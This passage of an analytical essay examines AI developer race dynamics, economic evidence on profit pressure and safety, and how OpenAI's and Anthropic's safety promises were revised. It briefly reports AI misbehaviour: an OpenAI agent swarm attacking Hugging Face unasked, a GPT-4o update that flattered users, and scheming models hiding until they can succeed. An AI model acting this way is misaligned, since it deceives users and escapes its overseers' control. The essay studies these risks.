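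Gan's "best" rule maximises the developers' combined payoff and ignores everyone else's. In another industry, people might call an agreement to follow it a cartel, and Gan notes that pacing agreements raise questions under competition law. Developers would also be tempted to cheat, because secretly speeding up would still improve a company's chance of winning the prize.

Developers could also remove the incentive to race by publishing their findings. If every developer published all its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no competition for the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so the developer would weigh the full added risk against the full gain in time. Gan proves that selfish developers would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

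This result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and any research it keeps secret restores some of the race. A leader would have little reason to publish first, because its rivals could use its findings while hiding their own. Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors, and it defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count the danger that criminals could use the published findings.

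### A developer with no close rival

A selfish developer becomes more careful when it has no competition at all. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing firms always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. A monopolist stops when the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the added risk to its existing profits. A firm in a close race has another reason to continue, because it can take business from its rival.

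The monopolist may still accept a great deal of danger. With one set of illustrative numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, it creates about a 44% chance of disaster, while two firms could create a risk of up to 78%. In Gan's main scenario, a developer alone behaves as it would under the common rule and accepts only a 6% chance. The two monopolists differ partly because the models use different numbers and partly because waiting achieves different things. Gan's developer slows down while safety research makes later models less dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* includes no safety research, so a firm can avoid danger only by stopping for good.

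Both results concern a developer that protects its own stake. Suppose Gan's lone developer could reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.2% by waiting one more month. It would refuse, because it requires a reduction of 0.25%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that month would save about 15 million lives on average. Waiting would also delay AI's benefits to the public, including any new medical treatments, and the developer ignores most of that loss too. It could therefore move too slowly for the public's good, but if extinction is a real possibility, it is more likely to move too fast.

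A developer that also cared about the harm to society would wait longer. Fudenberg and Koh note that this concern would make pacing easier to sustain in their model too.

The winner doesn't choose how to use its power in any of these models. In the 2013 model, a team that builds safe AI gets a payoff of 1 whether it shares the benefits or makes itself a dictator. Gan's model ends when AI surpasses human scientists and the winner collects its prize. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning profits, but they never use their AI to disable a rival or escape the law. A leader could therefore follow the most careful path in any of these models and still carry out the kind of takeover that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

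## Evidence from an experiment and from other industries

The firms in these models calculate which pace gives the highest payoff and keep to it, but people may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a simplified AI race against one another. Economists have also measured how companies in other industries handle safety when money is short or a rival is close.

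### An AI race played for money

Each volunteer ran an imaginary company and faced one rival online. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but then risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

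Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They took somewhat more risk in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, choosing Unsafe 64% of the time.

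The rules may explain why a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter more people. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize and carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

The remaining results come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In the clearest pattern, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe.

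Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that players who were ahead took fewer risks, but that conclusion depends heavily on how they analysed the data. The table gives the effect of each extra step of lead on the odds of choosing Unsafe. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this strong if a lead made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Analysis | Coefficient | Change in odds of Unsafe | p-value |
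|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | +0.106 | +11% | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Simple model, allowing for first-round choice | +0.065 | +7% | Above 0.1 |
| Full model | −0.238 | −21% | 0.113 |
| Full model, allowing for first-round choice | −0.296 | −26% | 0.048 |
| Preregistered model, designed to test attitudes to risk | −0.286 | −25% | 0.064 |

Only one of the five results passes the usual threshold, and only barely. The three negative figures apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the effect reverses. In the model that gives the 26% fall, each extra step of lead then raises the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19%.

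The game is also a poor test of how having a lead affects people's behavior. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders were the ones who had already taken more risks. A real developer can also get ahead by having better researchers or more chips. Only winners could suffer a setback in the game, so a player who was far behind had little to lose by choosing Unsafe, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the losers.

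Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when competition increases or disappears. It weakly supports the idea that developers match each other's risk-taking, since that result narrowly misses statistical significance in the preregistered model (p = 0.057), and it gives almost no support to the idea that a lead makes a developer careful.

### Companies short of money

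The evidence from airlines covers a longer period and involves much higher stakes. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

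The main estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years. That makes it less likely that profits and safety are linked only because well-managed airlines achieve both.

The link was strongest among smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect for the six largest, but she had too little accident data to show that the groups differed. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the safety regulator may watch them more closely. Either explanation would be reassuring about rich AI developers only if it also applied to them. They can raise money easily, but they don't have a comparable regulator.

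Rose also found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978. If competition alone reduced safety, accidents should have increased. But the government had kept its safety rules in place.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from more than 25,000 American workplaces with the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. A rise in debt equal to about 22% of a company's assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were not linked to debt in later years, so they probably didn't cause the borrowing.

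Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. Companies that hold a lot of cash may therefore be safer for reasons other than the cash itself.

To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress gave companies a temporary tax break on profits they brought home from abroad. In 2008 companies whose loans happened to fall due during the credit crisis struggled to replace them. Swings in oil prices changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses. By their estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers injury rates by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces, and they accept that each test has other possible explanations. Still,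 all three tests are unlikely to point the same way by chance.

A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate also went with a 6.1% fall in its value, so cutting safety may well have hurt the owners too. Cohn and Wardlaw think companies cut it anyway because the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The benefits of alignment research are also slow to arrive and hard to measure, probably more so than those of workplace safety.

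Lenders can make this pressure worse. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain more influence over its spending. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that the resulting pressure to cut costs harms workplace safety.

### Profit targets and new owners

A company with plenty of money can still be under pressure if investors expect a particular profit. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) reports more injuries at American companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider's *New Study Says Managers May Compromise Safety Due to Earnings Expectations* puts the difference at roughly 12%.

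A company that barely meets its forecast is more likely to have strained to do so. At these companies, higher injury rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. But Caskey and Ozel couldn't observe managers making the cuts, and companies that barely meet forecasts may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

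A later study of airlines found a similar pattern, which complicates Rose's result. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were much higher or much lower than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, it was 7% less likely to have an accident. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the goal, where a small saving could determine whether the airline reached it.

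Anthropic has faced profit forecasts of this kind since it listed its shares, although its founders have enough votes to ignore a missed one.

The type of owner can matter too. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied the effects of such ownership on American nursing homes. The data ran from 2000 to 2017, and most nursing homes already belonged to for-profit companies (Tradeoffs, *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality*, 2021). The researchers could therefore compare private equity with ordinary for-profit ownership, which separated the effect of private equity from that of the profit motive in general.

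Nursing homes owned by private equity firms took in healthier patients, which would normally lower their death rates. After correcting for this, Gupta and colleagues found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. Staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10% and estimated that it amounted to 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

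The 11% is an average for the patients whose choice of home the researchers' method could track, so it may not apply to all patients. Gupta and colleagues call the effects "nuanced", with harm to some groups of patients. In other industries, workplace injuries have fallen after private equity buyouts, possibly because managers no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter.

The nursing homes also had less financial slack after a buyout. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group citing the earlier version of the study, reports that interest payments rose by about 325% and cash on hand fell by about 38%. A frontier developer with large fixed payments for computing power is in a similar position if its revenue falls short, though it owes the money to suppliers instead of banks.

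### Competition over emissions tests

None of these studies isolates the effect of competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines a market where this is possible, because customers want leniency and the harm falls on other people. Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested at a licensed private garage. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail, which exposes everyone else to the exhaust.

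Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only 7% of cars fail, so one more rival leads a garage to pass about one in 100 of the cars it should have failed.

Several details suggest that competition caused the leniency. Garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those owned by police departments and universities, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Leniency also increased more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, which gave garages a reason to cheat.

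New garages became more lenient under competition than established ones did, presumably because they had few loyal customers. The AI equivalent would be a new developer that attracts users by offering fewer safeguards. Established developers would then have to decide whether to do the same.

The effect of one extra rival is small compared with the amount of cheating in this business. Earlier estimates for an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York suggest that garages wrongly pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Even a garage with no rival nearby may want to keep its customers happy. A leading AI developer could likewise weaken a safeguard that its users dislike, though it would risk less by keeping it than a developer with close rivals would. AI developers can also compete on price and capability, so they have less need to compete on leniency than New York's garages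 did.

### When business is booming

Research on mining shows why a rich company may not be safer, even if a shortage of money makes companies less safe. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines during swings in world prices. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money to spend on safety, but it also loses more revenue whenever it stops work for training or repairs. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose. When a price change gave mines more cash without making their extra output more valuable, injuries fell.

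Both effects apply to a successful AI developer. The $79.4 billion that Anthropic raised from its share sale is mostly the helpful kind of money, because the company has it whether or not it releases another model. Fast-growing sales are more like a mining boom, because they bring in cash but also make each month of delay more expensive. A developer that is nine months ahead may have so many eager customers that it is richer than ever but would also lose more money than ever by pausing.

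Wealthy companies can also choose to spend less on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the world's largest oil companies and could easily have afforded a new one.

In the years before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had plenty of cash and one main rival, Airbus. It spent tens of billions of dollars buying back its own shares. After Airbus started selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, Boeing responded in 2011 by fitting new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. A faulty reading from a single sensor could cause the MAX's software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

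Boeing could have paid for more cautious engineering and still returned a great deal of money to shareholders. Its cash didn't provide financial slack because managers had other plans for it. Boeing also had a strong selfish reason to be careful, since the crashes led to a worldwide grounding that cost it many billions of dollars. This weakens the argument that self-interest will make a leading AI developer careful enough. We can't tell from one case how much of the failure came from financial pressure, rivalry with Airbus or ordinary engineering mistakes. Boeing was also in a close contest with Airbus, while a leading AI developer might be months ahead of its rivals.

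### What carries over to AI

Most of the effects in these industries are modest. Financial pressure and changes of ownership shifted accident, injury or death rates by 5% to 12%. This is more consistent with competition and profit limiting managers' choices than with competition and profit determining them entirely. But a modest effect would matter more in AI. If the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone were 10%, raising it by a tenth, to 11%, would add 80 million deaths on average.

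Researchers can measure these effects because accidents are common enough to count. The airlines in Rose's study averaged more than one accident each per year, and the workplaces in Cohn and Wardlaw's had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees. Managers who cut safety can see the results, though sometimes late. If an AI developer halves its testing for dangerous behaviour, its managers and outsiders may see no difference for years, even if the cut was a mistake.

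Minor failures might warn of serious ones. Rose counted fatal and non-fatal accidents together because she thought they probably had the same causes. That assumption is reasonable for aircraft but much less so for a scheming model, which would try to avoid minor incidents until it could succeed at something serious.

The other industries also have stronger outside checks. Injured people or their families can claim compensation, and inspectors can shut a business down. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of emissions-testing garages in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, yet Bennett and colleagues still found that competition made garages more lenient. Profit pressure could have a larger effect on AI developers, who face fewer inspections and could not compensate anyone if their systems caused human extinction.

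The owners of a nursing home don't usually live in it, and mine owners rarely work underground, so other people suffer most of the harm when they save money on safety. The founders of an AI company share the risk of a global catastrophe, which gives them more reason to be careful, but none of these studies can show how much that would change their decisions.

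## What developers promised to do with a lead, and what became of the promises

Outsiders cannot check how much a founder fears a catastrophe, but a company can say in public how it would behave. A developer with no lead gives up nothing by promising to use one for safety. Once it is ahead, keeping the promise means holding back the products that bring in its revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. A promise is therefore worth little unless outsiders can tell when it applies and the company can't easily excuse itself from it.

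### Stopping to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a letter defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

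Keeping this promise would have been a very large sacrifice, but OpenAI named no one else to judge whether a rival was safe enough or close enough to building AGI. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be sufficient, a belief that would give it a strong reason to find fault with every rival.

By early 2025 Altman was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, according to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. If OpenAI knew how, its closest competitors probably weren't far behind. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to develop AI more carefully, has since overtaken OpenAI several times, and the two companies are still competing. OpenAI could reply that neither company is clearly ahead, so the promise doesn't apply. That is a fair reading of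 the charter, but under it the promise may never apply in a close race.

It is now unclear whether OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside for a rival still holds. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* lists the promise as surviving the 2025 restructuring along with the rest of the charter. On 26 April 2026 Altman published five new principles, which don't mention it, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) treats the promise as gone, although OpenAI has left the 2018 text on its website.

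### The profit cap and the computing pledge

OpenAI introduced its profit cap in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap was a promise to be benevolent, since it concerned who would benefit from AGI, not how safely OpenAI would build it. It would cost investors nothing unless the company became extremely profitable.

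OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in the 2025 restructuring, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change. Investors and the non-profit now hold ordinary shares, and the non-profit's stake was about 26% at the time. OpenAI had said beforehand that this stake would be worth more than $100 billion and that the new structure would let the company raise the capital it needed.

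Replacing the profit caps with a 26% stake probably helps the non-profit if OpenAI does well without winning the race to AGI. But OpenAI gave up its promise in the one situation the promise was meant for, which is winning that race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caps on all investors add up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually pays out $500 billion, the non-profit gets nothing under the caps but $130 billion from its stake. If OpenAI wins the race and pays out $10 trillion, the non-profit gets $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from its stake.

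In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike led a new team to do this research. Because the amount was fixed, the pledge would become easier to keep as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the whole pledge would equal less than 1% of what it had by July 2026.

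Chips were scarce at first, however, and other teams wanted them. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its chips, so outsiders learned of the problem only when the team broke up.

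A later figure from Anthropic suggests that a lasting 20% share would have been ambitious. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026.

### Adjusting to a careless rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the safety rules that contain its "High" and "Critical" thresholds. The revision allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's management would make these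 judgements, though its board could overrule them.

The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing them. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to lose control of its own model. Adjusting to rivals also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards.

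A developer nine months ahead would find this exception hard to use, since no rival would have released a model as capable as its newest one. At least on paper, OpenAI would have to follow its stricter rules if it had a long lead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. It would have to pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic still described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

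Anthropic changed smaller promises in the policy first. In its history of the revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

A more important change came to light in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because the model might help novices make biological weapons. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not fully kept that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it originally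 promised.

About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that very few employees were capable of such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. That may well be right, but a company that can revise its standard days before a release is both setting the standard and judging whether it has met it.

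By early 2026 the promise to pause was closer to taking effect. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate top-level research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. But it adds that "we cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Anthropic now publishes its own safety goals in a roadmap and will grade its progress on them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments.

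Anthropic argued that the risk to the world depends on every developer. It said that if a careful company paused while the others continued, that company would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### What counts as a significant lead

Anthropic did retain a promise to delay if it is ahead. The promise applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

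This is close to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. A developer nine months ahead that couldn't yet make the argument would have to use the time for safety, but it could resume development before its rival caught up, because Anthropic doesn't promise to fall behind.

Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April it clarified that this means progress in AI's overall capabilities, not just in researchers' productivity. Such a model may not be far off. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR may have used a different baseline, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic has nearly reached its own threshold.

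The lead is much vaguer, because Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or "significant". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" and wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks is a very substantial delay, a three-month lead ought to be significant. But Anthropic could just as easily say that a rival three months behind will "soon" have the same model.

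Uncertainty about rivals also makes Anthropic less likely to have to delay. It has to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. It admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether this condition holds and will have to use its best judgement.

The people who make that judgement work for Anthropic, which names no separate judge of its lead. Under its general procedure, Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some directors, if their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Amodei therefore helps decide whether the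 promise applies. He and the officer can also propose changing the promise, but the board must consult the trust before approving the change.

Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model had the risks under control and Anthropic did not. A single careless competitor would release it from this promise. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

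By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy three more times without restoring the old promise. It gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also stated more clearly that it can pause whenever it thinks it should, which any company can do without a policy.

### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led work on the new version of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and says the company is responsible for that impression. He also takes significant personal responsibility for the change.

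According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This mattered because a company can give itself the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Opus 4.6. Anthropic now promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models are just as risky. It can be more honest about such risks because admitting them no longer obliges it to stop. The public may get better warnings, but with less assurance that anyone will act on them.

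Critics replied that the old promise had never been as firm as it sounded. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that a pause had ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Another participant in that discussion had hoped that governments would turn policies like this into law, but he now thought this was extremely unlikely and that Anthropic was relying on transparency instead.

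Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had faith in the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as saying he was right "to call it empty". A reader there reasonably asked where he had said so in advance.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to change its policy. But for more than two years the company also benefited from a promise that sounded unconditional. Amodei has said that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and some of them may have had this promise in mind.

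### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

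An Anthropic co-founder proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't endorse the full plan.

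Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but they don't slow it down. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was offering to slow down, provided that Anthropic kept its position relative to its competitors.

The coordination also depends on governments, and neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed likely to meet Anthropic's conditions for slowing down. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to protect American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies may also need limited exemptions from antitrust law even to discuss coordination, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains.

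Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said the call for a slower pace concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, according to the Swedish site Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* ("Anthropic's prospectus contains both risks and demands for new models"). Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting technical progress. But he had also written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and many readers would have taken that to include Anthropic's next model.

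Anthropic was more direct with investors. Mowshowitz, writing for thezvi, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept evaluators but won't pace the frontier alone, because it thinks the rest works only if the whole industry takes part. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also told investors that rivals with looser safeguards might improve their models faster.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went somewhat further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The Spanish-language site Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei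 calls for laws to slow frontier AI") that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks in total. The wait that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" he had asked for in September. These figures are upper limits, because a developer could continue its research with older models during each wait. On this estimate, Anthropic has volunteered for between a sixth and a quarter of the delay it would accept if its American rivals had to wait too.

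Amodei made one promise without mentioning rivals. He believes that AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic itself would decide whether its belief had changed, and he named no test result that would change it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice that safety had become impossible and then stop. Mowshowitz also reports that the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI haven't received everything that "employee-like access" suggested, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

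### When promises give way

This record gives some support to the view that developers abandon promises whenever they become hard to keep. OpenAI removed the profit cap when it needed more capital, and its alignment team reportedly didn't get enough chips when they were scarce. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause as its models were getting harder to clear as safe.

But developers have kept some promises that took money and effort to keep. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place before it released Claude Opus 4. It also promised to write a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Neither step threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier, though a pause might have. This fits the more modest version of the selection argument.

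Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause, because it changed the policy before the promise applied. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than secretly breaking it. However, a company that revises its promises just before they apply will never technically break one, so its record of compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure.

Conditional promises are more believable because a company loses less by keeping them. Even the selfish firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could sometimes sustain a shared slowdown. Anthropic's promise about a significant lead is harder to keep, because the company would have to slow down while its rivals continued. The promise is believable mainly because Anthropic would stop waiting before it lost the lead, and because today's leads are too short to require it to wait at all.

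Anthropic could make the promise stronger by defining the lead in months and letting someone outside the company decide whether it has one. It could also agree to wait for a fixed period when it isn't sure how close its rivals are. It would give up little by making these changes now, while its rivals are only weeks behind. If it waits until it is nine months ahead, the people deciding how much of the lead to give up will have a stake in keeping it.

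## Safety decisions that cost money, and how they were taken

No developer has yet had to decide whether to use a nine-month lead for safety work, but developers regularly decide whether to delay a launch, stop a training run or turn down a customer. How much such a decision reveals depends on what the company gave up, how close its rivals were, and whether something had already gone wrong.

### Launch dates and test periods

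OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that summer that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date in advance. Safety staff had about a week to run the company's new tests for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the results. Testing for longer would have let Google go first. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. In August it published the model's system card, which rated the risk "medium", low enough for release under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI probably didn't release anything dangerous by hurrying, but staff would have faced the same deadline if the results had been worse.

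In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, but some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up the work and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That answer is fair for tests that software can run overnight, but less convincing for faults nobody has thought of yet, because people need time with a model to find them.

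OpenAI had a close rival both times, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

Later that April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they told it. OpenAI had started using customers' thumbs-up ratings in training, which probably made the problem worse. Before the release, some of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, the standard tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version, so the company released it. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, and it admitted that the release had been a mistake. Users had noticed the fault at once, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix it quickly.

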